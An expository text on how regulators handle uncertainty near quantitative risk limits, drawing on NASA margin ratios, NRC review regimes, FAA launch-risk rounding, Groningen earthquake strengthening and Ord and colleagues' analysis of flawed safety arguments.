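The rules have the advantage of being simple and needing only data that toxicologists can get. Toxicologists cannot ethically give people a suspected poison to find out how much harms them, so a full probability distribution for human sensitivity might be little more than guesswork. But a standard factor does not depend on how bad a false rejection would be. Under the error-cost rule, a food colouring that manufacturers can easily replace should have a much wider margin than a chemical that keeps drinking water free of disease, even if the animal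 data are identical.

### NASA's allowance for unknown risks

NASA's engineers routinely keep reserves for cost, mass and schedule because they expect early estimates to be too low. The agency's rules on the probability of losing a crew did not require a similar reserve. In its 2014 report, NASA's safety advisory panel called for a healthy margin between calculated risks and the highest acceptable risk. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2016), in *Developing probabilistic safety performance margins for unknown and underappreciated risks*, tried to work out how large this margin should be.

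They compared the total risk of new systems with the known risk, which is the part a good PRA would have included at the time. The difference comes from dangers that nobody had thought of, or that people knew about but underestimated. They call the difference divided by the known risk the margin ratio. If the ratio is 4, the total risk is five times the known risk, so the assessed risk must be no more than a fifth of the limit. The table gives their suggested ratios and the highest assessed risk that would meet a limit of 10 in 100,000 at each ratio.

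| Margin ratio | Kind of system | Main evidence | Highest assessed risk, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or other cycles of use, with the risk no longer falling | Shuttle and three launcher families after 125 flights | 10 |
| About 1 | New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety as a priority | Delta launcher | 5 |
| About 2 | New, with some of the problems in the next row | Atlas launcher; Shuttle with later improvements | 3.3 |
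| About 4 | New technology or tightly linked parts, with strong time pressure, a hierarchical management and safety ranked no higher than cost or schedule | Shuttle | 2 |
| Up to 9 | As above, but with extreme time pressure | Soyuz and Molniya launchers | 1 |

If the station in the example were the first of a new design, its assessed risk of 3 in 100,000 would pass with a margin ratio of 2 and fail with a ratio of 4.

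The ratio of 4 comes mainly from the Shuttle. Benjamin and colleagues compared NASA's retrospective estimate of the risk before each flight with the risk a PRA would have shown if neither Challenger nor Columbia had been lost. To get the PRA figure, they replaced the early probabilities of a booster failure and of damage from debris with the much lower values analysts gave after NASA had dealt with those problems. Just before Challenger's last flight, the retrospective estimate was about five times the PRA figure. The ratio depends on the assumption that a careful analyst in 1986 would have considered both dangers as unlikely as they later became.

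Launch records support a similar number. Among launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1999, 28% of the first five launches failed, four times the rate over all launches. Benjamin and colleagues estimated each launcher's early failure rate from the number of flights it took to reach ten failures, which was 19 for Atlas. They estimated that early total risk was 3 times known risk for Atlas and 10 times for Soyuz and Molniya, but acknowledged that other researchers' methods give significantly different early rates. Delta inherited its design from an earlier rocket whose faults engineers had mostly found, and its total risk was about equal to its known risk. That implies a margin ratio of 0, so the suggested ratio of 1 for such systems is more cautious than the Delta data alone support.

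The nuclear evidence is weaker. An American study in 1975 predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is four times the predicted rate. But with only three accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from slightly below the prediction to nearly 12 times it. The prediction was also for American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design.

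Estimating unknown risk as a fixed multiple of known risk assumes that unknown risks shrink when engineers reduce known ones. Benjamin and colleagues defend this assumption with the inspections that NASA introduced after the loss of Columbia. Astronauts began inspecting for damage in orbit because foam had fallen during launch, but they could also find damage from tiny meteoroids. Benjamin and colleagues accept that a narrow repair would not have this effect. Suppose a station has a known risk of 2 in 100,000 and an unknown risk of 8 in 100,000, and its operator halves the known risk by replacing one unreliable valve. A regulator who assumes that the unknown risk is four times the known risk would now put the total at 5 in 100,000, although it is 9 in 100,000.

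Benjamin and colleagues present their ratios as rough guides, based mostly on spaceflight. The ratios apply only where the PRA is complete by ordinary standards, so an operator who leaves out earthquakes cannot rely on the allowance to cover them. Still, for a complicated new system, a weakly supported ratio of 4 is probably closer to the truth than the ratio of 0 that a regulator implicitly uses by making no allowance.

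### Whether caution is counted twice

Operators often complain that regulators count the same caution twice by comparing a pessimistic estimate with an already strict limit. Nuclear regulators do something like this when they check whether a reactor's fuel would survive an accident. Mendizábal and Pelayo (2008), in *Regulatory Challenges Posed by the "Best-estimate Plus Uncertainty" Methodologies*, explain that the limit is a deliberately low estimate of the point where damage begins. Analysts compare it with a deliberately high estimate of the conditions in the accident.

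Suppose, as an invented example, that fuel damage begins at about 1,300°C, with a standard deviation of 50°C, and the regulator sets the limit two standard deviations lower, at 1,200°C. Analysts expect the fuel to reach 1,100°C, also with a standard deviation of 50°C, and add two standard deviations to be safe. Their figure of 1,200°C just meets the limit. Each margin allows a 2.3% chance of error, but the fuel is damaged only if its temperature exceeds the true damage point, and the chance of that is about 0.23%, a tenth of what either margin allows alone. If the regulator accepted a 2.3% chance of damage, the expected temperature could be nearly 60°C higher.

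The complaint about double counting is weaker when the limit is a level of risk. A regulator may deliberately underestimate the point at which fuel is damaged, which is a physical fact, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year doesn't underestimate any such fact. HSE did not present that figure as an allowance for errors in PRAs. A regulator can set a strict risk limit because it thinks people should have that much protection, and add a safety margin because it is unsure whether they have it, without counting anything twice.

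Real double-counting happens when two margins cover the same doubt. Suppose the station's analysts report its 95th percentile, 3 in 10,000, as their estimate, and the regulator, unaware of this, applies the acceptance limit of 1 in 100,000 that it designed for medians. To pass, the station would need a median of 1 in a million, and its chance of exceeding the risk limit would then be about 0.05%. Under the error-cost rule, a test this strict would make sense only if a false acceptance were about 2,000 times as bad as a false rejection, and nobody chose that ratio.

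The testing company Kiwa makes an exception to its usual decision rule when a test method's limit already includes a guard band, because it considers a further one unnecessary. Risk regulators could also avoid redundant margins if they recorded which summary of the risk estimate each limit assumes, such as the mean or an upper percentile, and which errors each margin covers.

Two margins can be justified together if they cover different errors. NASA's allowance corrects for dangers missing from the analysis, which make the estimate too low on average. A guard band covers the remaining uncertainty, which could make the estimate too high or too low. With a margin ratio of 4, an error factor of 10 for the corrected estimate and a 5% test, a station's assessed median would have to be below 2 in a million, a fiftieth of the limit. That is very strict, and an operator who objects can dispute the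 margin ratio, the error factor or the ratio of costs.

People cannot have such a dispute when the caution is hidden. In *On the Functional Failure and Quantification of Margins*, Serghiuta (2011) gives the example of a more accurate model that predicts hotter fuel in an accident than analysts had expected. The change looks acceptable if the new temperature is still below the limit, but nobody can tell how much the chance of failure has risen, because the plant's PRA does not represent the margin. Serghiuta, who worked for Canada's nuclear regulator but wrote in a personal capacity, wants analysts to quantify margins so that they can detect lost margin and avoid unnecessary restrictions on the plant.

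Nuclear analysts have a way to do this for accident calculations, and American rules have allowed it since 1989 for accidents in which a reactor loses its coolant. They run a realistic model many times, choosing its uncertain inputs at random each time. Mendizábal and Pelayo describe the usual statistical method, which works whatever the shape of the distribution. After 59 runs, there is a 95% chance that the highest result is above the true 95th percentile, because the chance that all 59 fall below it is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. If the highest result is below the limit, the analysts have good evidence that at least 95% of the possible outcomes are too. The calculation is still cautious because it assumes that some safety equipment fails in the accident, and it still depends on the model being right.

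## Results close to the limit

The station in the example has a median risk of 3 in 100,000 a year and, with an error factor of 10, a mean of 8 in 100,000. Its limit is 10 in 100,000, so it passes if the regulator judges it by the mean. It would fail if the true mean were more than a quarter higher, and few analysts could rule out an error that small. The regulator can accept a result this close to the limit, refuse it or ask for more evidence, and agencies differ in how they choose.

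### Four regimes

Drouin and colleagues describe the NRC's written procedure for handling results close to a limit. It applies when the operator of an American reactor uses a PRA to support a change to the plant or its operating rules. The NRC's staff begin by comparing the mean estimate with a numerical guideline. The closer the two are, the more justification the operator has to give. Part of the evidence is a peer review of the PRA by outside experts.

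| Regime | Mean estimate | What the NRC's staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below the guideline by a factor of about ten or more | Generally accept a qualitative argument that uncertainty does not affect the decision, and do not audit the PRA |
| 2 | Within a factor of about ten of the guideline, but not approaching it | Read the peer review more closely, but probably do not audit the PRA |
| 3 | Slightly below or slightly above the guideline | Expect measures that compensate for the risk, and probably audit the main issues |
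| 4 | Clearly above the guideline | Usually refuse, unless the change reduces the plant's overall risk, and audit the PRA in more depth |

By these rules, the station in the example would be in regime 3. If its error factor were 3, its mean would be 3.7 in 100,000 and it would be in regime 2, even though its 95th percentile, 9 in 100,000, would be almost at the limit. The staff choose the regime by the mean, but they may also consider the spread in regime 2, and they look at it more closely in regimes 3 and 4.

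A factor of ten is a sensible boundary for regime 1. If a lognormal estimate has a mean of one-tenth of the limit, the chance that the true risk exceeds the limit is at most 1.6%. This holds for any error factor, because raising the error factor while keeping the same mean also lowers the median. The 1.6% does not account for risks left out of the estimate, such as earthquakes.

### The order of the review

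The staff look for omissions first, then uncertain input values, then doubtful models. This order makes sense because a comparison with the guideline means little if the PRA leaves out a large share of the accidents. An operator may leave out a hazard if it can show, for example with a pessimistic upper bound, that the hazard would not affect the decision. If the operator does not show this convincingly, the staff will probably not accept the PRA as support for the request.

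The staff next consider how uncertain input values affect the result. Even if they are not satisfied, they do not reject the request until they have examined the models too, because the operator's case for a result near the guideline may depend on both.

A model takes much more work when its result is close to the guideline. If the mean is well below the guideline, the operator tests the model's doubtful assumptions and has to defend only those that could bring the result up to the guideline, which Drouin and colleagues call "key" assumptions. If the mean is at or above the guideline, every relevant assumption counts as key.

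A crude test is often enough to show that doubt about an assumption doesn't matter. Suppose analysts assume that control-room staff fail to open a certain valve once in 100 attempts, and that accidents involving this failure contribute 1 in 10 million a year to a plant's risk. Nobody is sure of the 1 in 100, so the analysts instead assume that staff always fail, which raises the contribution to 1 in 100,000. A total risk of 2 in 100,000 would then rise to 3 in 100,000, still far below a guideline of 1 in 10,000, so the assumption cannot change the decision. A total of 9.5 in 100,000 would go over the guideline, and the analysts would have to find out how often staff really fail to open the valve.

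### What the operator can do

An operator whose result is too close to the guideline can refine the analysis by replacing crude assumptions with more realistic ones. The operator then has to repeat the checks on input values and models, because the refined analysis may depend on new assumptions.

The operator can also request a more limited change. If its PRA does not cover fires, it can limit the change so that it does not affect any equipment that protects against them. The fire risk then stays the same, so nobody has to calculate it.

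Another option is to compensate for the extra risk, for example by posting someone to watch for fires while a fire barrier is out of place. Drouin and colleagues want the operator to show that the measure suits the danger. A fire watch can help if the likely fires grow slowly, but it is useless against a violent electrical fault.

Finally, the operator can promise to monitor the equipment. Suppose it wants to relax the special quality requirements for some pumps, and no accepted model predicts how much less reliable they will become. The operator can assume that the pumps will fail three times as often, show that this would have little effect on the plant's risk, and then count failures to check that the rate has not more than tripled. Pumps fail often enough for this check to work, but the accident itself is too rare to monitor this way.

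The Electric Power Research Institute, the American power industry's research body, worked through a hypothetical case. A plant is allowed to run for three days while part of its cooling system is out of service, and it asks for seven. The first calculation shows that the risk could exceed the guidelines. The result meets the guidelines after the analysts remove some pessimistic assumptions from the fire analysis and the plant adds compensating measures. When the analysts then try other models, some results show that the risk could again exceed the guidelines, so they identify further measures the plant could take.

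### How firm the boundaries are

The NRC gives numerical guidelines for such changes in Regulatory Guide 1.174, but it calls the numbers indicative and the lines between the regions "intentionally blurry". It wants to keep some discretion, and it does not think a PRA can settle which side of a line a plant is on. An operator can therefore argue that the NRC should treat its result as if it fell in a better region, for example because part of the analysis is pessimistic or because the change has benefits that the PRA does not count. The operator also has to look for harms that the PRA does not count, such as extra work for the control-room staff.

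When a result approaches or slightly exceeds a guideline, the NRC asks what the change is for, whether a less risky version would be practical, and how much risk earlier changes have added. If it didn't ask about earlier changes, an operator could make twenty changes that each add 0.9 in a million a year. Each would fall in the region of very small increases, but together they would add 18 in a million a year, more than the NRC would normally consider in a single request.

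Some procedures let operators approve changes themselves, and the boundaries are then firm. An operator cannot approve a change whose result is even slightly above the guideline, and must send the case to the NRC if it wants to go ahead. This division is sensible, because an operator that could use discretion in its own favour would probably do so.

Blurred boundaries are also easier to defend here because the NRC's guidelines are stricter than the minimum protection it requires. The NRC set them that way partly because of uncertainty and partly because new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry. A plant slightly over a guideline has therefore used some of that margin. A blurred boundary would be harder to justify if the limit were the highest risk that anyone should have to bear.

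### Rounding launch risks

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, deals with close results by rounding. It limits the expected number of casualties among the public from each launch. The limit used to be 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and distant blast effects. *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced this with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, expressed to one significant figure. An estimate of 149 in a million rounds to 1 in 10,000 and passes, while 151 in a million rounds to 2 in 10,000 and fails.

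ACTA, a company that had developed a tool for calculating the uncertainty in such estimates, objected that the difference between 100 and 149 in a million was real and significant. It argued that the FAA had in effect raised the limit to 50% above the one NASA and the US Air Force used.

The FAA replied that nobody can estimate launch risk precisely enough for the difference to mean anything. The Delta II rocket had failed in 9 of 227 launches before it carried NASA's GRAIL mission, so analysts had an unusually long record to work from. Their estimates of the chance of failure on that flight still ranged from less than 2% to more than 4%, depending on whether and how they allowed for improvements to the rocket. For a new rocket that has succeeded on its first two flights, the FAA's standard method gives a 28% chance of failure on the next. The FAA calculates about a 20% chance that the true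 figure is at least twice that.

This evidence supports the FAA's claim that nobody can reliably distinguish a launch risk of 100 in a million from one of 149. But it equally suggests that nobody can reliably distinguish 149 from 200, and the FAA's rule allows a launch at 149 and forbids one at 200. Rounding moved the boundary from 100 to 150 but left it just as sharp, and uncertainty could also have justified moving it below 100.

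How far rounding lets an estimate exceed the limit depends on the limit's first digit. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, rounding to one significant figure lets through estimates up to 50% above the limit. ACTA suggested a limit of 9 in 100,000, which would let through estimates up to 9.5 in 100,000, about 6% above the limit. The FAA rejected the suggestion because it would imply more precision than the estimates have. That objection is fair, but rounding to one significant figure still doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of uncertainty.

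The main benefit of rounding is that fewer launches exceed the limit and need a waiver, which the company has to prepare and the FAA has to process. The FAA expected the change to save industry and government between $8.3 million and $16.7 million. ACTA also proposed an approach closer to the NRC's, already used at American test ranges, in which the required analysis and precautions increase above 30 in a million and again above 100 in a million. The FAA saw potential value in this but considered it too large a change for that rule. Current regulations in the eCFR, the online edition of American federal rules, still limit the public's risk to 1 in 10,000 per launch, and allow 2 in 10,000 for people working at neighbouring operations.

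### A separate class for doubtful cases

Engineers who assess dams in the United States commonly rate their confidence in their risk estimates. Low confidence means that new information could easily change the estimate enough to affect the decision. Suppose two dams have the same estimated risk, slightly above the guideline, but engineers have drilled and tested the foundations of only one. The owner has good reason to start repairs on the tested dam and to investigate the other before deciding whether to repair it, perhaps lowering its water level in the meantime.

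The Dutch government did something similar on a large scale in Groningen, a province where gas extraction has caused earthquakes. It had set a norm that a person's yearly chance of being killed by a building collapsing in an earthquake should be at most 1 in 100,000, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. In 2018 it decided to end gas extraction by 2030, which would make the area safer, and had to work out which buildings still needed strengthening. A regional water board, Waterschap Hunze en Aas (2018), pointed out how uncertain the calculations were. The gas company estimated that between 0 and 7,200 buildings would fail the norm in 2019.

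In its advice that year, *Gevolgen voor de veiligheidsrisico's en versterkingsopgave*, the Dutch mines regulator, SodM, recommended a safety margin. It judged each building by the 90th percentile of its risk, because much about the ground and the response of buildings was unknown and the calculations did not include every uncertainty. According to *Gaswinning* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2018), a letter from the economics minister to parliament, about 2,100 buildings were expected to fail the norm and came first for inspection and any strengthening. The government put about 7,000 more in a separate class because they were expected to meet the norm but failed it at the 90th percentile. Officials would inspect those before deciding whether to strengthen them.

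A regulator using only the expected risk would have ignored the 7,000 buildings, while using only the 90th percentile would have meant treating all 9,100 alike. With a separate class, the regulator uses the percentile only to decide which buildings to inspect. The advantage over the FAA's rounding is that a doubtful result leads to an inspection instead of an automatic pass. However, this requires a lot of work, because the doubtful class was more than three times as large as the class expected to fail.

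### When further study pays

More evidence is worth paying for only if it might change the decision. Suppose a regulator accepts a station when its mean risk is below the limit, and that a wrong decision costs k for each unit of distance between the true risk and the limit. Suppose also that the uncertainty follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and that the estimate is d standard deviations from the limit. The most the regulator should pay to learn the true risk is then

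value of perfect information = k × s × [φ(d) − d × (1 − Φ(d))]

where φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at d, and Φ(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d.

The table shows the results if s is 3 in 100,000 and a wrong decision costs £10 million for every 1 in 100,000 of difference between the true risk and the limit. No real study reveals the true risk, so the last column gives the value of a study that would halve the standard deviation.

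| Standard deviations from the limit | Term in brackets | Value of learning the true risk | Value of halving the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | £12 million | £10 million |
| 1 | 0.083 | £2.5 million | £1.6 million |
| 2 | 0.008 | £250,000 | £90,000 |

A study of a station whose estimated risk is exactly at the limit is worth over a hundred times as much as the same study of a station two standard deviations away. The regulator's decision has a 50% chance of being wrong at the limit but only about a 2% chance two standard deviations away, where the study would usually confirm what the regulator was going to do anyway.

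Whether a result counts as close to the limit therefore depends on its uncertainty. The bell curve fits most risk estimates poorly, but the same calculation works for lognormal ones. With a median of 3 in 100,000, an error factor of 10 and the same costs, learning the station's true risk would be worth about £37 million. With an error factor of 3, it would be worth about £1.2 million, although the median is the same distance from the limit. The NRC's regimes account for uncertainty here only through the mean.

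### When delay costs more than it teaches

A study also takes time. Suppose the station is finished and each month of delay costs £1 million in lost electricity, so waiting three months for a study costs £3 million. If the station's risk estimate is one standard deviation from the limit, a study that halves the uncertainty is worth £1.6 million, so the regulator should not wait for it. If the estimate is exactly at the limit, the study is worth £10 million, and waiting is reasonable if the study itself costs less than £7 million.

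Waiting has a different drawback if the station is already running, because its neighbours bear the risk in the meantime. The regulator can limit their exposure by allowing a higher risk only for a fixed period. In Groningen, the minister decided in 2015 to allow a risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year in existing buildings for five years. SodM considered safety inadequate if buildings failed the norm for longer than that, so it wanted the strengthening finished before 2021.

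Gathering more evidence can take too long to be useful. SodM identified about 3,100 buildings that failed the norm with its safety margin but would meet it from 2023 without any strengthening, because a new nitrogen plant would allow the country to use much less Groningen gas. If inspecting and strengthening them took more than five years, the work would not help them meet the norm. SodM thought that only a standard solution for each type of building, without separate inspections, would probably be fast enough. Some houses would then be falsely rejected and strengthened unnecessarily, in exchange for acting in time. SodM advised that another 2,100 or so buildings, which would meet the norm by 2021 anyway, did not need strengthening.

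The wider programme was slow. According to DutchNews' *NAM director calls for rethink on Groningen earthquake damage* (2021), officials had by then inspected only half of the 26,000 homes identified as possible problems, and 2,000 had been strengthened. The director of NAM, the gas company, claimed that only 50 of the 26,000 needed the work. NAM had an interest in a low number, but if he was even roughly right, thousands of households had waited years to learn that their homes were safe. Theodor Kockelkoren, the head of SodM, said that the chance of deaths in a severe earthquake was still too high and called for much faster strengthening (DutchNews, 2023). He also warned of an "invisible crisis" of stress and health problems among residents, so delay also harms people whose houses turn out to be safe.

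Before ordering a study, a regulator should ask whether any possible result would change its decision soon enough to matter. Inspecting a suspect valve might change the decision within a week, but waiting for more accident-free years would not change it soon enough.

### Analysing again until the result passes

Operators usually refine an analysis when the result is too high, but have no reason to spend more money on it when the result is low enough. This makes dangerous plants more likely to pass, even though each refinement may well make the analysis more accurate.

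Suppose a station's true risk is 1.5 times its limit, and that independent estimates scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.7 in the natural logarithm, which is an error factor of about 3. One estimate has a 28% chance of falling below the limit. If the operator can commission up to three and stop at the first that passes, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.28)³ = 0.63

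With a single estimate, a station exactly at the limit has an even chance of passing. Allowing the operator up to three attempts gives the same chance to a station at 1.8 times the limit, so it has much the same effect as raising the limit by 80%.

Real re-analyses share data and much of the model, so they are not independent, and the chance of a different result is smaller than this. But analysts who are trying to lower a result look for pessimistic assumptions, and correcting only those can make the total less accurate. Suppose a station's true risk is 12 in 100,000, and its PRA overstates the risk from fire by 4 in 100,000 and understates the risk from flooding by the same amount. The errors cancel, and the station correctly fails a limit of 10 in 100,000. If its analysts then find and correct only the error about fire, the result falls to 8 in 100,000 and the station passes, although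 its true risk is still above the limit.

Refining only the estimates that exceed the limit is sound if the first estimate is an upper bound. Analysts can then start with a crude, pessimistic calculation, accept every plant that passes, and spend their time on the rest. The NRC allows for this, noting that analysts would typically need to explore the biases in a PRA only if the result challenges a guideline. But it also acknowledges that a PRA's approximations can bias the result in either direction. If the first estimate could be too low, a pass does not show that the plant is safe, and analysts need to look for optimistic assumptions as carefully as for pessimistic ones.

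One remedy is to fix the method before anyone sees the result. The Dutch rules for chemical plants largely do this by prescribing the software and the failure rates. If a regulator allows refinements, it can require the operator to list and justify each one in advance, and to report the result whether the estimated risk rises or falls.

A regulator can also set a stopping rule, which specifies how many analyses the operator may do and how it must combine the results. If the operator has to commission three independent estimates and submit their geometric mean, a station at 1.5 times its limit has a 16% chance of passing, compared with 63% if the operator can submit the lowest. A station at half its limit has a 96% chance of passing with the geometric mean, compared with 84% with a single estimate. Further analysis reduces both kinds of error under this rule because the mean includes every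 result.

Independent reviewers can help if they examine passing results as well as failing ones. The NRC's staff concentrate on results near the guideline, where a small error matters most. But if estimates scatter around the true risk with an error factor of 10, a plant at 1.5 times its limit has about a 3% chance of an estimate below a tenth of the limit, where the staff generally do not audit the PRA. Auditing a random few of the plants with estimates this low would give the NRC a chance of finding such errors and discourage operators from relying on a light review.

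## Doubt about the analysis itself

NRC staff give the lightest review to estimates far below the guideline. This makes sense if the analysis is broadly right, but a very low estimate can also come from a mistake. An analyst who overlooks an accident sequence, or believes something false about the plant, may report a low risk with a narrow error range, because the range covers only the doubts the analyst thought to include.

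Suppose a chemical plant has to keep its nearest neighbour's yearly risk of death below 1 in a million. The plant's cooling fails about once in ten years, and a computer then has to shut the plant down. If the computer fails too, the neighbour dies. The designers calculate that the computer fails once in every 10 million times it is needed, which makes the yearly risk 1 in 100 million, a hundredth of the limit.

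### If the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation like this gives the probability of harm only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability also has to include the case where the argument is flawed:

P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the designers have made a serious mistake, and that the computer would then fail once in ten demands. The yearly risk would be 1 in 100 if they had made the mistake, so the total is

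(1/100,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/100 × 0.001) ≈ 1/100,000

This is ten times the limit, even though the designers' argument is 99.9% likely to be sound. Their own figure contributes only a thousandth of the total, so the total would barely change if they calculated that the computer was ten times as reliable.

The same correction matters much less when the estimate is higher. It would raise the nuclear station's mean risk from 8 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000, which is still below its limit of 10 in 100,000. NASA's allowance for unknown risks instead multiplies the estimate. Even the largest allowance NASA suggests would raise the chemical plant's risk only to 1 in 10 million, which is within the plant's limit.

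### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into errors of calculation, model and theory. An error of calculation led NASA to lose a spacecraft at Mars in 1999, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test made an error of model. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had ignored the reactions of one form of lithium in the bomb. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years from its rate of heat loss, before anyone knew that radioactive decay also heats it.

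Uncertainty is usually divided into parameter and model uncertainty, but a wrong unit or an undiscovered source of heat doesn't clearly fit either category. An analyst can't test for such mistakes by varying the inputs, because every run of the model contains them. Measures of how much an omission matters, such as Zhu's, are similarly limited, because someone has to think of the omitted event first.

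Ord and colleagues used error rates in medicine to estimate how often arguments fail. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong roughly 1% to 2% of the time, even though they know a mistake could kill someone. Ord and colleagues think risk assessors are probably better at arithmetic, but not by many orders of magnitude, and that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation is not unreasonable.

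Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. A safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, used about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

None of this evidence comes from industrial safety, so 1 in 1,000 is a rough guess for the chemical plant. It is still hard to believe that the chance of a serious mistake is as low as 1 in 100 million, and if it is far higher, the designers' figure is unreliable.

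### The risk if the argument fails

The least certain number in the calculation is the 1 in 100, the yearly risk if the designers are wrong. The plant would pass if that number were below about 1 in 1,000.

A safety argument can be flawed even when the facility is safe. The Brookhaven study relied partly on the fact that natural particle collisions had not destroyed the Earth. This was a flaw, because people could only observe this on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the flaw after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion a year.

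Most flaws are probably small. Suppose that, of every 100 flaws the designers might have made, 90 would make the true risk ten times their estimate, 9 would make it a thousand times their estimate, and one would make it 1 in 100 a year. The average risk if the argument is flawed is then about 1 in 10,000 a year. The total comes to about 1 in 9 million, and the plant passes easily. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to choose the probability of a flaw and the risk if there is one together, using the same definition of "flawed". Flaws are more common but less dangerous on average if the definition includes minor errors than if it includes only mistakes that would make the computer useless.

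A regulator can sometimes estimate the missing number from the record of similar plants, which doesn't depend on the designers' argument. Suppose those plants have had one fatal accident in every 10,000 years of operation. Then 1 in 10,000 a year is a reasonable figure for the risk if the argument fails, and the plant again passes.

No such record exists for an unprecedented danger. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up near Geneva, critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord and colleagues asked how small the rest of the formula would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If the most anyone would accept is 1,000 expected deaths, a disaster that would kill 6.5 billion people would need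 a probability below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought this figure too low to assume without further argument.

But the 0.15% figure also needs an argument. A flaw in the safety report would remove one reason to think the collider safe, without giving a reason to think it dangerous. People would be left with the probability of disaster they assumed before reading the report, and Ord and colleagues accept that nobody has much idea what that probability should be. The formula shows that 10⁻⁴⁰ is not a believable overall probability, but it does not show that the risk was too high.

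Some critics object that doubt about an argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than calculated. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate close to zero can hardly fall but has plenty of room to rise. Others worry that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for the pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. A chemical plant could plausibly kill its neighbours, so its designers still need to consider that they might be wrong.

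### A second argument

The designers can reduce the chance of error by finding another argument for the same conclusion. Ord and colleagues praise the LHC's safety analysis for doing this. The analysts first gave reasons to think that any black hole would evaporate at once. In case that was wrong, they argued that a lasting black hole could not lose its electric charge. Only if it did could the collider's black holes be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless. In case that was wrong too, they showed that either the black holes would grow too slowly to matter, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

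Suppose a second team finds a separate argument that the chemical plant's computer is reliable, also with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. If the two arguments are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total risk falls to about 2 in 100 million. But the teams may have read the same faulty drawing. If one in ten of the first team's flaws also affects the second team's argument, the chance that both are flawed is about 1 in 10,000, and the total risk is slightly above the limit of 1 in a million. A second argument is therefore most useful if it relies on different data and comes from people who have not seen the first.

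### What testing can show

Testing the computer directly would avoid the need for an argument, but very low failure rates need impossibly long tests. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, engineers need a failure-free test long enough to make this chance 5%, so

t = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

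*Risk acceptability and tolerability* gives a common aviation target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this for one aircraft system would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies day and night would shorten the test to 340 years. If one copy failed during the test, the total needed would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

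A test of practical length supports a much weaker claim. Suppose engineers consider every failure rate equally likely, then run a system for 10,000 hours (just over a year) without a failure. They should then give it only a 50% chance of running another 10,000 hours without failing. A system that met the aviation target would have a 99.999% chance.

Engineers may try to get round this by testing parts separately. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, each with a 3 in 100,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. If they fail independently, both fail on about one flight in a billion. Confirming the figure for one computer takes only 100,000 hours of testing. But if 1% of failures affect both computers, perhaps because they run the same software, both will fail on 3 flights in 10 million, 300 times the target. The engineers would again need about 3 billion hours of testing to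 show that shared failures are rare enough.

Testing is much better at ruling out the worst flaws than at confirming a very low failure rate. Confirming the chemical plant designers' claim of one failure in 10 million would take about 30 million successful shutdowns. But the plant passes as long as a flaw would not raise the yearly risk above about 1 in 1,000, so the computer only has to work at least 99 times out of every 100 it is needed. About 300 successful shutdowns in a row would give 95% confidence of that. If a flaw made the computer fail one time in ten, its chance of passing all 300 tests would be about 1 in 50 trillion.

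Testing works only if the tests resemble real emergencies. Ord and colleagues mention a standard Java search program that people used for nine years before anyone found its error, because the error appeared only with very long lists. A shutdown computer could likewise pass 300 tests at normal temperatures and fail every time the plant overheats.

### Approval without proof

Nobody tests an aircraft for 3 billion hours before airlines fly it, so the authorities that approve it have to rely on other evidence, such as how carefully engineers designed the systems and checked the software. This evidence makes a serious flaw less likely, which reduces the second term in the formula, but it doesn't measure the failure rate. An engineer can follow every step of a good procedure without knowing whether the result fails once in a billion hours or once in 10 million.

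A regulator can also require protection that does not depend on the calculated probability. In *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles*, the risk researcher Terje Aven gives the example of living quarters on offshore platforms. Norwegian rules require fireproof panels on walls that face the drilling and processing areas, even if analysts think a fire there is unlikely on a particular platform. Fires do happen on these platforms, and the panels will protect the crew whether or not the analysts' estimate was right.

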